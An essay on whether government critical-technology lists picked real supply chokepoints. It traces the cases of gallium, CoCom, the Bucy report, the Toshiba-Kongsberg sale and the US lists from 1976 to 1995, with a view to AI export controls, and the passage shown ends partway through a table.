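# How well government critical-technology lists have picked chokepoints, and what that means for AI controls

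## What a critical-technology list is and how to tell whether it picked a chokepoint

A critical-technology list is a government document naming the technologies that a state considers essential to its security or prosperity. Governments have drawn up such lists since the 1970s, the United States more often than any other. Some guide research funding and investment. Others are law, and companies need a licence to export anything on them. Many of the lists reflect a concern with the leverage a state gains by controlling a supply that another cannot do without. Several states have now used such supplies against one another, so we can check whether the lists included the right technologies.

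Refiners recover gallium as a by-product of aluminium, and chipmakers turn it into gallium arsenide and gallium nitride, compounds used in radars, 5G networks and chargers for electric cars. In 1989 the Pentagon ranked the preparation of gallium arsenide and similar semiconductors second on a list of 22 critical technologies, according to a chart in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Twenty-Two Most Critical Technologies*. The stated aim was to produce high-purity wafers and thin films for microelectronics.

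The trouble came in the supply of raw gallium. China produces 95 to 98 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, and Bromley, Freymann and Suzuki (2026) describe how Beijing used that position in *Critical Conditions*, an essay for the Hoover Institution at Stanford. China required export licences from August 2023, banned sales to the United States in December 2024 and placed controls on the extraction technology a month later. It suspended the ban in November 2025. A year later it extended the suspension, but only until 27 January 2027, according to *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua.

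The Pentagon's 1989 entry had the right element but the wrong step of production. An official acting on it would have funded better wafers, and the entry gave no reason to look at Chinese aluminium refineries. Whether the entry counts as foresight depends on what kind of list it was on, what a chokepoint is, and how closely an entry has to match one.

### Priority lists and control lists

The Pentagon's list was a priority list, meaning one that guides research, investment or attention but has no legal force over trade. *Defense Technology Base*, a 1992 report by Congress's auditors at GAO, says the Pentagon used its list to plan investment in future research and development. In a November 1989 law, Congress had defined critical technologies as those "essential for the United States to develop" for long-term security or prosperity. This definition is based on how much a technology matters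 to the country, and doesn't consider who else makes it or whether a buyer could get it elsewhere.

The United States still has no working definition of "criticality", according to *National Objectives, Technology Criticality, and Technology Assessment*, a chapter from a one-year American pilot project called the National Network for Critical Technology Assessment (NNCTA). The chapter also concludes that earlier lists often did little more than reflect stakeholder interests.

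A control list, by contrast, is a legal list of items that may need a licence to export. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces most of it. Each entry has a code, the export control classification number (ECCN). In 3A090, the code for advanced AI chips, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for finished equipment and components, as opposed to materials, software or know-how. An exporter first finds the entry that matches the product. The reasons for control listed in that entry, together with the destination country, determine whether the sale needs a licence. If it does, the exporter applies to BIS and names the buyer and the intended use. BIS consults other departments, including Defense and State, and then approves the sale, refuses it or attaches conditions.

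Other exporting states run similar systems. Many belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members have agreed on a common control list since 1996. It succeeded CoCom, the Western committee that coordinated embargoes during the Cold War. Each member writes the agreed entries into its own law and makes its own licensing decisions. In 2018 the US Congress tried to connect identifying important technologies with controlling them. Section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act requires a search for "emerging and foundational" technologies to add to the US control list.

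Many entries contain a threshold, a number above which the control applies. For AI chips, BIS uses total processing performance (TPP), which is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, a threshold BIS set in October 2023 for the most powerful chips. For AI models, the measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, written as a power of ten such as 10^26. A control on a model covers its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who has a copy of them can run it.

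Thresholds are easy to apply because an exporter can check a data sheet to see whether a product is controlled. But they encourage manufacturers to design products just under the limit, and they become outdated as ordinary goods improve, as happened repeatedly with the limits on computer speed.

A government can also control exports by customer. An end-use control is a licence rule that depends on who will use an item and for what, whatever its specifications. China's 2024 notice on gallium restricts sales by both item and customer. One clause bars, in principle, the sale to the United States of dual-use items (goods with civilian and military uses) related to gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials. Another bars the sale of any dual-use item to American military users. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports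 that Beijing has suspended the first clause but kept the second. An American chipmaker can therefore buy gallium again, while a military buyer, on paper, cannot. The restriction on military buyers works only as well as China can track where the metal ends up.

Neither form of control does much if the target can buy a comparable item from a country that does not apply the control, a condition called foreign availability. The exporting state then loses sales without gaining leverage.

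### Important things and chokepoints

An input is a chokepoint if few suppliers control it, it has no ready substitute and it takes years to replace, so that cutting it off hurts. In *Weaponized Interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) used "chokepoint effect" for a state's ability to deny its adversaries access to a network such as SWIFT, which carries messages between banks. The idea also applies to goods. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on the AI supply chain, places power at the upstream end with a country that has a near-monopoly on refining and exercises that power through export licences rather than prices.

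Plenty of important things fail the definition. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, give the example of the M240 machine gun. Infantry platoons cannot do without it, but most countries can build or buy one easily, so no supplier can hold anyone to ransom over it. Their theory puts the difference into a formula:

strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is an asset's economic or military usefulness. An externality is a harm or benefit to the nation that individual firms or military services leave out of their decisions. For instance, a company that buys from the cheapest foreign supplier does not bear all the harm to the country if that supplier stops selling. Nationalization is how much the effect falls on one nation rather than equally on its rivals. Because the three factors multiply, a zero in any of them makes the result zero. Wheat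 is important, but its supply is so open that depending on it creates no externality. Ozone is important and has an externality, but its loss would harm rivals equally. Integrated circuits score above zero on all three factors.

Ding and Dafoe then distinguish three ways in which an externality can arise:

- The cumulative logic covers assets with high barriers to entry, such as aircraft engines, where experience and scale keep newcomers out.
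- The infrastructure logic covers assets whose benefits spread through the whole economy, as those of the railways did in the nineteenth century.
- The dependency logic covers essential inputs with few substitutes and a supply that someone could plausibly cut.

Only the dependency logic describes a chokepoint. A government may have excellent reasons to invest in something like railways even when no foreign state has leverage over it. The people who drew up priority lists often had the other two logics in mind, or no logic at all, as Ding and Dafoe complain of the American lists from the years of rivalry with Japan. A list can therefore be a decent guide to research even if it identifies chokepoints poorly. The logics do overlap. Chokepoints often last because of barriers to entry, and chips fit all three descriptions.

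Ding and Dafoe's example of dependency is nitrate, which Germany needed for explosives in the First World War. Chile produced almost 80 percent of the world's supply, and the British blockade cut Germany off from it. Germany got around this chokepoint and did not run out, because its chemists had learned to make synthetic nitrogen. Without that, they note, Germany might have lost the war much earlier.

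Bromley and colleagues base their method on that possibility. They use criticality to rank dependencies against one another, and the ranking changes as markets move and targets respond. They score each dependency in four layers: where the good comes from and who uses it, whether a hostile state could and would cut it off, whether a friendly supplier is itself open to pressure or sabotage, and how quickly buyers could adapt. They assume by default that most dependencies deserve a low or medium rating. If a state has already tried a cutoff, they treat the result as the strongest evidence available.

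Gallium rates high on the first two layers because China dominates production and loses almost nothing by withholding a minor by-product. It rates low on the third, since the countries best placed to expand production are stable democracies. It rates medium on adaptation. International prices rose by 150 percent or more, yet Bromley and colleagues found no public evidence that any production of gallium-nitride defence equipment had stopped. Gallium kept arriving through third countries, Japan had its own production, and firms had stockpiles. The overall rating is medium and rising, because those buffers are shrinking. One trigger for a higher rating is China's suspension ending without renewal, which was due in November 2026 until a two-month extension moved the date to January. Adaptation can also be reversed. Japan built alternative supply chains within several years of the 2010 rare-earth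 scare, but new suppliers can fail if the dominant one increases supply again and undercuts them.

### Why the last few percent of a market matter so much

How large must a supplier's share be before it confers leverage? The answer is very large, and the leverage climbs steeply near the top. The economists Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, derive this from a standard trade model in which a buyer spreads its spending on an input over versions from several foreign countries. Suppose suppliers with a combined share s of that spending withdraw. The cost to the buyer of assembling an equally useful basket of imports then goes up by the factor

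(1 / (1 − s))^(1 / (σ − 1))

Here σ, the elasticity of substitution, is a number above 1 that measures how easily buyers can swap one country's version for another's. The remaining suppliers' share, 1 − s, is in the denominator, so the cost grows without limit as that share approaches zero. The table gives results for a σ of 2, which represents a hard-to-replace input, and a σ of 6, the value Clayton and colleagues use for goods in general.

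| Share of imports cut off | Cost multiplies by (σ = 2) | Cost multiplies by (σ = 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.15 |
| 85% | 6.7 | 1.46 |
| 90% | 10 | 1.58 |
| 95% | 20 | 1.82 |
| 99% | 100 | 2.51 |

In the middle column, raising the dominant supplier's share from 85 to 95 percent triples the damage, while raising it from 50 to 60 percent increases the factor only from 2 to 2.5. A target can defend itself by finding other suppliers. If it finds another source for 9 percent of its imports, cutting the dominant supplier's share from 99 to 90 percent, the factor falls from 100 to 10. Clayton and colleagues argue that for a small or medium-sized economy, an alternative provider with a tenth of the market is enough to withstand much of the pressure. The right-hand column shows that a huge share of something easily replaced gives only modest power.

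The formula covers only the imported basket. The full model also allows for domestic production and for how much of its total spending a country devotes to the input. It describes the medium run, after buyers have rearranged their purchases, so it leaves out the first months of a shock. For gallium, a 95 to 98 percent share corresponds to a factor of 20 to 50 in the middle column, but the price actually rose about two and a half times. The comparison is loose, since China barred sales to one country and the model assumes a complete withdrawal from the buyer. Still, it agrees with the Hoover finding that the market adapted better than expected given how concentrated supply was.

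Clayton and colleagues caution that the broad sectors for which they measure shares can hide narrow inputs, such as rare earths, over which one country has almost complete control. A government compiling a list can miss a chokepoint in the same way if it assesses "microelectronics" as a whole, because it may see many suppliers and overlook the one material they all buy from the same place.

### Scoring a list

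The test has four possible verdicts. A hit is a chokepoint that a government named specifically on its list before the supply gave any state leverage. A late listing is a chokepoint it named only afterwards, and a miss is one it never named. A false alarm is an entry that a government named specifically but that never gave anyone leverage. The verdict is the same whether the government that wrote the list ended up holding the chokepoint or suffering from it.

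Some entries are too broad to score because almost any later event would confirm them. All three of the recent American priority lists that NNCTA compares include biotechnology in some form. If a foreign state withholds an antibiotic ingredient, a gene sequencer or an enzyme, any of those lists could be credited with foreseeing it. An entry counts as specific only if a reader at the time could have told from it which supply to watch. By that standard, the Pentagon's 1989 list missed raw gallium, though it came close.

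A second problem is that a broad list will include many chokepoints by chance. If a list covered a fraction f of all candidate technologies and its makers had drawn the entries at random, it would still include about f of the later chokepoints. Subtracting f from the share of chokepoints on the list therefore shows how much better than chance it did. A list that covers 80 percent of the field and contains 9 of 10 chokepoints beats chance by 10 percentage points. One that covers 5 percent and contains 4 of 10 beats it by 35 points, though it missed more than half of them. The narrow list's result is also much less likely to be luck. If each chokepoint independently had an 80 percent chance of being on the broad list, 9 or more of the 10 would be on it more than a third of the time. If each had a 5 percent chance of being on the narrow list, 4 or more would be on it about once in a thousand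 tries.

Both numbers are less precise than they look. No register of candidate technologies exists, so f is always an estimate, and the result for a broad list is sensitive to it. Lowering the estimated coverage from 80 to 60 percent raises the margin over chance from 10 points to 30. Chokepoints also tend to be used in groups, such as chips, chipmaking tools and chip materials, so ten cases may provide only as much evidence as four or five independent ones.

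The margin over chance doesn't measure the consequences of false alarms, which depend on the type of list. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) write in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, an article in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, that most industries are not strategic, either because no state controls enough of the supply or because substitutes are easy to find. Any long list will therefore consist mostly of things that never become chokepoints. A false alarm on a priority list may mean some research money goes to a field that turns out to be merely useful, while one on a control list means lost sales and sometimes a customer who learns to build the item domestically.

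The first weakness of this kind of scoring is hindsight. Scorers already know that gallium and rare earths mattered, so they will be tempted to read that into vague wording. The rule about specific entries reduces this temptation but doesn't remove it.

Listing can also change the outcome it is supposed to predict. If a government puts an item on a control list and then refuses licences, it has helped make its own prediction come true. If a listing instead prompts officials to build a stockpile or pay for a second supplier, that may remove a real chokepoint and make the entry look like a false alarm. Ding and Dafoe concede that their own theory faces a related problem, because nobody can rerun history with a better list, and too many other causes affect a nation's wealth and power to isolate the list's effect.

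When a control works, a company never applies for the licence or a shipment never leaves port, so there is no event to count. The same is true of coercion, as Clayton and colleagues point out in the magazine article, because the most powerful threats are never carried out if the target gives in beforehand. The record of open cutoffs therefore probably leans towards cases where the target thought it could hold out. To partly correct for this, they use language models to search earnings calls and analysts' reports for measures that governments have threatened but not taken.

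The last difficulty is that judging an entry takes time, which matters most for the newest lists. NNCTA estimates that it may take 10 to 30 years or more to tell whether a policy for a critical technology achieved its aim. It is fairly safe to call an entry from the early 1990s a false alarm if it has never given anyone leverage, but an entry from 2022 that hasn't yet done so still may.

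## The US military's list of critical technologies, 1976 to 2016

The American effort to list critical technologies for export control began with the Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (February 1976), better known as the Bucy report. The Pentagon's research director had asked the board, a body of outside advisers, to examine how American technology was reaching Communist countries. J. Fred Bucy, an executive vice president of Texas Instruments, led the task force that did the study.

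Bucy's group wanted the United States to guard design and manufacturing know-how and to worry much less about finished products. Four subcommittees, on airframes, jet engines, instruments and semiconductors, reached this view separately. Know-how lets a country make future products as well as current ones, and a seller who has taught it cannot take it back. Engineers who took a finished product apart rarely learned how to manufacture it. The subcommittees ranked 17 ways in which technology passes between countries. Factories delivered ready to run and licences that included extensive teaching ranked at the top. Ordinary product sales ranked near the bottom, with sales brochures and trade exhibits.

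The task force also singled out "keystone" equipment, the one special machine that completes a production line when everything else on the line is general-purpose. A keystone machine is nearly a chokepoint, because the line is worth little without it and the buyer has no ready substitute. But the concept does not cover how many suppliers make the machine. Bucy's group knew that the United States was no longer the only source of advanced goods, yet none of the five questions it proposed for sorting licence applications concerned rival sellers.

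Bucy's group expected tighter control of know-how to go with looser control of nearly everything else. The Commerce Department was receiving more than 200 licence requests a day and giving a routine product sale as much attention as a deal to build a factory. The group wanted officials to approve most product sales quickly, accepting that some undesirable technology would get through. It also distrusted end-use statements, in which a buyer promises to use an item only for civilian work, since nobody could stop a factory from later switching a machine tool to military production. Executives from companies such as General Electric, McDonnell Douglas and Intel sat on the subcommittees. Freer product sales suited their firms, but stricter limits on licensing and joint ventures did not, so self-interest explains only part of the advice.

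The group argued that a technological lead decays, because the country behind advances by its own efforts and by picking up what has become common knowledge. Any list of critical know-how therefore needs constant revision, which caused trouble for every later attempt to follow the group's advice. The Pentagon had asked for every technology that deserved protection to be identified, but the group studied four industries as models instead and did not write a list.

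### The 1979 law

The Export Administration Act of 1979 made the Secretary of Defense responsible for a list of "militarily critical technologies." The act took its categories almost word for word from the Bucy report: design and manufacturing know-how, keystone equipment, and goods that come with sophisticated operating or maintenance know-how. An item belonged on the list if the target countries did not have it and exporting it would permit a significant advance in one of their military systems.

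Congress required a list "sufficiently specific to guide the determinations" of any licensing official, with a first version due by 1 October 1980, and said the list would become part of the Commerce Department's control list. But an item could go onto the control list only if Commerce and Defense both agreed, and the president had to settle any disagreement. Commerce could therefore keep a Pentagon entry off the control list unless someone took the dispute to the White House.

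The definition covered technology that an adversary lacked and would find useful, and did not require the Pentagon to show that the adversary could not get it elsewhere. In other parts of the Act, Congress told Commerce to review foreign availability continuously and generally to drop licence requirements that other suppliers made pointless. Because the definition applied only to American technology that others might want, even a perfect list would have missed an American dependence on foreign gallium. The preference for know-how drew attention further away from materials. As late as 1991, a subpanel concluded in the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* that advanced materials were in general not militarily critical, but that the skill of designing and fabricating weapons from them was.

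### CoCom

An American list could do little alone, because Western Europe and Japan made many of the same goods. The United States and its allies settled common policy in CoCom, the Coordinating Committee on Multilateral Export Controls, which they had set up in 1949. In 1987 a panel of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, described how CoCom worked in *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls*. The committee met in Paris, had no treaty basis, and by then included Japan and every NATO country except Iceland. It kept separate lists for munitions, nuclear items and dual-use goods. Members had to agree unanimously to add an item. Every member also had to approve each sale of the most sophisticated goods to a Communist country, while each government decided for itself on sales of the least sophisticated.

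One of CoCom's three grounds for listing a dual-use item was closer to the idea of a chokepoint than anything in the American law. It covered items in which the target countries had a deficiency that hindered military production and that they were unlikely to overcome within a reasonable period, so it accounted for the time needed to replace a supply. CoCom also partly solved the problem of alternative suppliers, because most of them were members.

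The members disagreed about how much to control. Canada, Britain, France, West Germany and Japan had argued for years that a much shorter list would be more credible and easier to enforce, and Bucy had also recommended a shorter list. The United States controlled additional items on its own and claimed authority over American goods re-exported from one foreign country to another. *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls*, another chapter of the same National Academies study, found that foreign firms unaffiliated with American companies filed only about 10 percent of the applications to re-export American goods. Most foreign firms either did not know they had to apply or ignored the rule.

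The Pentagon meant to turn entries from its new list into proposals for CoCom. *Integrating the Critical Technologies Approach into the Defense Export Control Process*, written around 1981 by its consultants Van Atta, Cauley and Gandle, set this as one of four goals, along with using the list in the Pentagon's own licence reviews and in American regulations. The consultants warned that the workload might prevent proper assessment, since one deputy director handled incoming cases under legal deadlines. In *Technology and East-West Trade* (1983), the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a research agency of Congress, judged that the goal of denying a list of critical technologies to the Soviet Union was "far from being fulfilled". It reported that critics at home found the list too inclusive, while allies held different views of what was militarily significant.

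### How the list grew

The Pentagon hired the Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded research centre, to run the project. The institute formed a working group for each field, with experts from government, industry and universities. Each group looked for technologies that met the legal definition and tried to agree on the values, such as a speed or a degree of accuracy, at which they became critical. The members were volunteers, and some of those selected took part only informally or not at all because their employers had other work for them. The groups also had no common standard for "militarily critical", which one chair defined for the members and others left to individual judgment.

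Experts have more reason to call technologies in their own field critical than to leave them out, so the military list grew long. In its later form it had 20 sections and more than 500 data sheets, from 2 on biomedical technology to nearly 80 on lasers, optics and sensors. At its fullest it contained more than 680 documents and drew on about 500 experts, according to the DoD Inspector General (2016), the Defense Department's internal watchdog. By comparison, the Pentagon's 1989 priority list had 22 entries.

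The Pentagon kept the list secret until November 1984, when it released a public version and admitted that secrecy had made the list less useful. *U.S. Lists Technology Export Curbs* (Halloran 1984), a New York Times report, described 20 categories of know-how, followed by keystone equipment and materials. Some entries were narrow, such as machines for making and inspecting filters, while others covered whole fields, such as artificial intelligence. The artificial intelligence entry is too broad to score, though it may look far-sighted now. A few years later, *NAS Panel Calls for Reform of US Export Controls*, in the materials-science journal MRS Bulletin, called the list a growing catalogue of "virtually every high technology known". If that was even roughly right, finding later chokepoints on the list would be little evidence of its compilers' skill.

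The list's breadth was also the main reason Commerce and State did not adopt it. GAO's *Defense Technologies* (2006) traced the complaint back to 1982, when both departments and private companies told GAO that the list was not specific enough for daily use. An official reviewing a licence application needs to know whether a particular model of machine, going to a particular buyer, falls above or below a control threshold. Commerce had its own list for that, which by 1987 ran to 240 entries over 128 pages.

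GAO's *Protecting Defense Technologies* (2013) reports that officials told auditors a list precise enough for licensing might have to be at least partly secret, because exact values reveal what the military considers decisive. Exporters could not have checked their products against a secret list. The public list remained too vague for licensing officers and was legally only a recommendation, and the Pentagon had no agreed way to make it more precise.

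### The Toshiba-Kongsberg sale

A precise entry can fail too, as one of the best-known technology leaks of the Cold War shows. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese subsidiary of Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union large computer-controlled milling machines for shaping ship propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the control units. The machines went to a Leningrad shipyard that built submarines. Smoothly cut propellers make less noise, and Western navies relied on noise to track Soviet submarines.

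CoCom's list covered these machines because it barred machine tools that could cut along more than two axes at once, and the Toshiba model was well over that limit. CoCom had also stopped granting exceptions for the Soviet Union after the invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, so the buyers could not get the machines legally. Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that its product was a simpler model within the limit, and the ministry accepted this. An employee of a trading company involved in the deal alerted CoCom in 1985. Japanese officials questioned Toshiba Machine, believed its denial and dropped the matter until the United States pressed them with more evidence. The case became a public scandal in 1987, and Toshiba's chairman and president resigned. In 1988 Congress barred the companies responsible from the American market for three years.

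It is still uncertain how much the sale helped the Soviet navy. American officials blamed it for quieter submarines, but Soviet submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines could have made a difference, and Soviet spies had separately learned how well the US Navy could hear the submarines. CoCom had named the right kind of machine, with a usable threshold, before the sale. The control failed at a licensing office that relied on the exporter's own paperwork. Bucy's group had warned of a similar weakness in 1976, noting that the safeguards on computer sales depended on sellers reporting their own customers.

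The allies had been urging a shorter list, but supporters of export controls drew the opposite lesson from the scandal. *How Export Controls Defend the National Interest* (Lichenstein 1987), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, argued that leaks through allied countries were a reason for stronger controls. The allies' case still holds, though, because an inspector with fewer machines to check might have looked harder at this one.

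### Whether the controls slowed the Soviet Union

Defenders of the Cold War lists can point to evidence that the lists hurt the Soviet Union. The National Academies panel reported intelligence estimates that the Soviets paid at least twice the market price for dual-use goods they obtained illegally. The Farewell papers, Soviet documents acquired by French intelligence, indicated that the country met only about a third of its requirements for Western technology each year.

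According to the same documents, about 70 percent of the Western items that Soviet agencies sought and obtained were under some form of export control. The share was the same in the early 1980s as in the late 1970s, when Western controls were looser. The panel concluded that controls delayed a determined, well-funded buyer and raised its costs, but rarely stopped it.

The 70 percent figure suggests that officials had listed much of what Soviet buyers wanted, but the lists were also broad. The panel estimated that as much as half of American non-military manufactured exports in 1985 went out under individual or bulk licences. If controls covered about half the field, a share of 70 percent is about 20 percentage points higher than chance would produce. This comparison is rough, because the 70 percent figure covers Soviet acquisitions from the whole West, while the licensing estimate covers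 American exports by value. It may also understate the lists' accuracy, because it leaves out items that the controls blocked.

In 1985 the Pentagon tried to estimate the benefit of export controls in dollars. Military and technical experts picked 79 cases involving important and advanced technology from a pool of 2,000 licence applications. They estimated that approving these would have saved the Soviet Union between $6.6 billion and $13.3 billion over 13 years, and cost the West slightly more than that in extra defence spending. The National Academies panel was sceptical because nobody had checked whether the Soviet Union could get the technology elsewhere or was capable of using it, and because the Pentagon did not provide the supporting data when asked. Even if the estimates were right, the benefit came from 4 percent of the applications.

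Licensing officers were spending their time on the other 96 percent. Applications for individual licences rose from 71,369 in 1981 to 122,606 in 1985, or nearly 500 every working day, more than double the rate that had alarmed Bucy's group. In a sample the panel examined, two-thirds were for goods that any CoCom member could already ship to China without consulting the others. A US customs officer abroad told the panel, "We spend most of our time chasing after PCs." Washington had adopted Bucy's language of critical technologies but not his recommendation to allow most product sales.

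All of this evidence concerns the lists that governments enforced. The Pentagon's own list could affect Soviet access only by influencing those lists, and the auditors who later looked for that influence found little.

### Three audits and the end of the list

CoCom's members dissolved the committee in 1994, and almost two and a half years passed before the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it, according to a U.S. House of Representatives report. Under the new arrangement, no member can veto another's sales. The enemy the Pentagon's list was written for and the strict committee it was meant to supply were both gone, but the Pentagon still had a legal duty to maintain the list.

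By 2006 the Pentagon had not updated 9 of the 20 sections for ten years, although it aimed to revise each one every four years. GAO also found that checks on new material were weak. The programme sent updates to 20 offices for review. Eight reviewers said they or their organisations lacked the expertise to judge whether the lists were complete or accurate, and five received updates but never commented. The programme counted silence as agreement after 30 days, and its managers took the lack of comments as a sign that the process was working.

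The list was so out of date that it still described microprocessors as militarily critical at levels that Commerce had stopped controlling. The same kind of lag made successive speed limits on computers obsolete. In 1996 the Air Force had forbidden its export specialists and intelligence analysts to base decisions on the list, allowing them to use it only as a desk reference or dictionary. That order was still in force ten years later. The Defense Technology Security Administration, the Pentagon office that handles export licences, did not use the list either.

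The Pentagon then tried to fix the list. It doubled the budget to $4 million a year, issued an instruction in 2008 that required every section to be updated every two years, and revised 15 sections in 2009 alone. In 2011 it cut the funding, disbanded the working groups and took the public version offline. Commerce and State officials told GAO for its 2013 audit that losing the updates had not impeded their licensing work. The Pentagon's export office relied instead on 50 engineers of its own and an informal network of specialists.

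That testimony counts against the list but is not conclusive, because some of the experts in the working groups had also helped the export office evaluate changes to the Wassenaar list. Their knowledge may have reached the actual controls even if no one consulted the document. A programme official also told GAO that informal advice leaves no record for later officials to examine and does not ensure that similar cases get the same answer.

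The list's most satisfied users worked outside export control. Counter-espionage officers used its categories to sort reports of foreign attempts to obtain American technology, and its breadth did not bother them. Weapons managers consulted it when deciding which components to protect against tampering. They liked the idea of a shared reference but complained that some entries were out of date before publication. When the updates stopped, the counter-espionage service began planning its own reference. These uses make a good case for the list as a common vocabulary, but they justify only a modest, well-maintained reference work, which is much less than Congress ordered in 1979. Such a work could be useful even if its compilers had not picked the right chokepoints.

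The inspector general found in 2016 that nobody had updated the list since 2011. A 2008 instruction to use it was still in force, so officials who followed it risked relying on obsolete information. In 2015, the Pentagon had tried to free itself from the legal requirement to keep the list. The 1979 Act had lapsed in 2001, but presidents had kept its provisions in force through emergency powers that they renewed every year. The Pentagon asked for the August 2015 renewal to leave out the list. Commerce objected that the exemption would need repeating every year and could complicate the renewal, and the notice went out without it. In response to the inspector general, the Pentagon said it was cancelling the 2008 instruction and would direct its staff to the control lists that Commerce and State maintain. Congress repealed most of the 1979 Act, including the duty to keep the list, in a law that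 the U.S. Code dates to 13 August 2018.

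## The American national lists of 1989 to 1998

Congress ordered the 1979 list out of concern about the Soviet Union, but the next American lists were a response to competition from Japan, an ally. During the 1980s Japanese companies sold better and cheaper products than their American competitors and got them to market faster. According to Lewis Branscomb's 2003 essay *What's Next for Technology Policy?* in Issues in Science and Technology, Senator Jeff Bingaman of New Mexico insisted in 1989 that the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) name the "critical technologies" that deserved federal investment. The project began as a defence investment plan, Branscomb writes, and turned into a search for the capabilities that American companies needed to compete.

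The Pentagon sent Congress its list of 22 critical technologies on 15 March 1989 and issued a new version each year. The Commerce Department listed 12 "emerging technologies" in 1990 that it expected to create new products and raise industrial productivity. A National Critical Technologies Panel, which OSTP's director appointed under the November 1989 law, named 22 technologies in March 1991. The second and third reports in that series came out in 1993 and 1995. Associations of aerospace and computer companies also drew up lists.

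Commerce predicted that by 2000, if trends continued, the United States would trail Japan in most emerging technologies and Europe in several, according to *Technology Policy and Critical Technologies* (1991), the National Academy of Engineering's review of the reports published up to then. The Council on Competitiveness, a private body of business, union and university leaders, concluded in 1991 that the country had already lost several technologies that industry depended on. It called on President George H. W. Bush to make "critical generic technologies" a national priority and to move research money from defence and basic science to commercial projects, the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported.

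The council also noticed that American companies tended to stay ahead in creative work close to basic research and to fall behind where production needed a lot of capital, where manufacturing skill mattered most, or where foreign governments had singled out an industry for support. High capital costs keep newcomers out, so the council had described one of the conditions in which chokepoints form. But it was concerned with lost competitiveness and did not ask who might cut off a supply.

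### Why the lists named broad fields

Many American officials distrusted "industrial policy", meaning government support for chosen industries. The Bush administration's 1990 technology policy got around this by accepting a federal role in research that was "generic" and "precompetitive". The president's science adviser defined a generic technology as one that could be applied to many products across many industries, and typically not something that companies sell. Research was precompetitive if it came before a company could tell whether the technology had commercial potential. According to the National Academy of Engineering's review, this approach was attractive because it spreads the benefits of public money widely and makes the money harder for special interests to capture.

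A chokepoint is usually a specific item already on sale, such as a refined metal or a particular machine. A government looking for general technologies that are not yet on the market will tend to miss it, even if its experts do their work well.

The Pentagon's list became more general during these years. In 1989 gallium arsenide preparation had its own entry. The first of 21 entries in the Department of Defense's *Critical Technologies Plan* (1991) was "Semiconductor Materials & Microelectronic Circuits", and its one-line description did not mention gallium. The Council on Competitiveness was more specific. According to Mehuron's *Gaining Ground in Critical Technologies*, the technologies it tracked included gallium arsenide, display materials, and equipment for making and testing integrated circuits.

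The government had been building a tool that could have supplied more detail. From 1984 to 1990 the Defense Intelligence Agency ran Project Socrates, a classified system that tracked how many years other countries were ahead of or behind the United States, and which know-how, equipment and materials accounted for the difference. GAO's *Foreign Technology* (1992) reports that Socrates had data on individual components and parts, and that the agency also meant it to provide information on foreign availability for export licensing. The Pentagon cancelled it in July 1990. Agency officials blamed its cost. People involved with the project told the auditors that it had lost support because senior officials thought its reports promoted an industrial policy, and the agency withheld a Socrates study of high-definition television for that reason. The project's replacement held data only on flat-panel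 displays, and the agency abandoned it in late 1991.

GAO also asked the compilers of the Pentagon, Commerce and White House lists how they had used information about foreign technology. They had relied on briefings, their agencies' own experts, intelligence reports and conversations with one another, a process they described as "very informal and unstructured". A committee can learn from such conversations which foreign laboratories are doing good work, but they are a poor way to find out how many companies make a given chemical.

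### How the White House made the 1995 list

The third report in the White House series, the White House's *National Critical Technologies Report* (1995), came out in March 1995. An appendix, *Technology Selection and Analysis* (1995), sets out the procedure. Congress had asked for no more than 30 technologies. The staff started from a list of candidates, which came from various Defense Department documents according to AIP's *New Report Provides Praise But Caution for U.S. Competitive Position* (1995), a news bulletin from the American Institute of Physics. They then kept every candidate that met "one or more" of eight criteria. Five of these concerned economic prosperity:

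- The technology supports a research goal that the administration has announced.
- It contributes to the scientific and technical base that at least one American industry needs to compete globally.
- It has potential economic importance, either soon, if the advance is incremental, or later, if it is a breakthrough.
- It belongs to a field with a high rate of discovery.
- Industry needs it, but private companies will not pay for enough of the research without federal help.

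The other three concerned national security:

- The technology makes an essential contribution to future needs in combat.
- It makes an essential contribution to the administration's priorities for defence research.
- It is essential to some other requirement in the Pentagon's 1994 science and technology plan.

A technology had to meet only one of the eight criteria, so each additional criterion made the list easier to get onto. Suppose a technology picked at random had a 30 percent chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others. Its chance of meeting at least one would be 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94 percent. If the White House had required four of the eight, the chance would have been 19 percent. The real criteria overlap, since a technology that meets one defence requirement will often meet another. But even if the eight amounted to only three independent tests, about two-thirds of randomly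 picked technologies would pass, and the actual candidates were not random, because someone in the Defense Department had already thought each one worth writing down.

Under these criteria, a technology could qualify because private companies would not fund it, while a related one could qualify because a thriving industry depended on it. A candidate failed only if it had no prospect of economic importance, no industry that relied on it, no essential military use and no place among the administration's goals. Few technologies that an official would propose fit that description.

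Federal agencies then reviewed the draft. The White House asked them to reflect the current importance of each technology, fill in gaps and make sure the draft included the most important applications. The last two tasks add material. A review group gave final approval. Its members included an under secretary of energy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the acting deputy administrator of NASA, according to the White House's *National Critical Technologies Review Group*. Their agencies ran research in the fields under review, so they had little reason to remove those fields.

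The result was 27 areas in seven categories:

| Category | Areas |
|---|---|
| Energy | Better generation; more efficient use; storing energy and getting it to users |
| Environmental quality | Pollution control; monitoring; cleaning up and restoring damaged sites |
| Information and communication | Communications; sensors; software and toolkits; computer systems; components; intelligent complex adaptive systems; information management |
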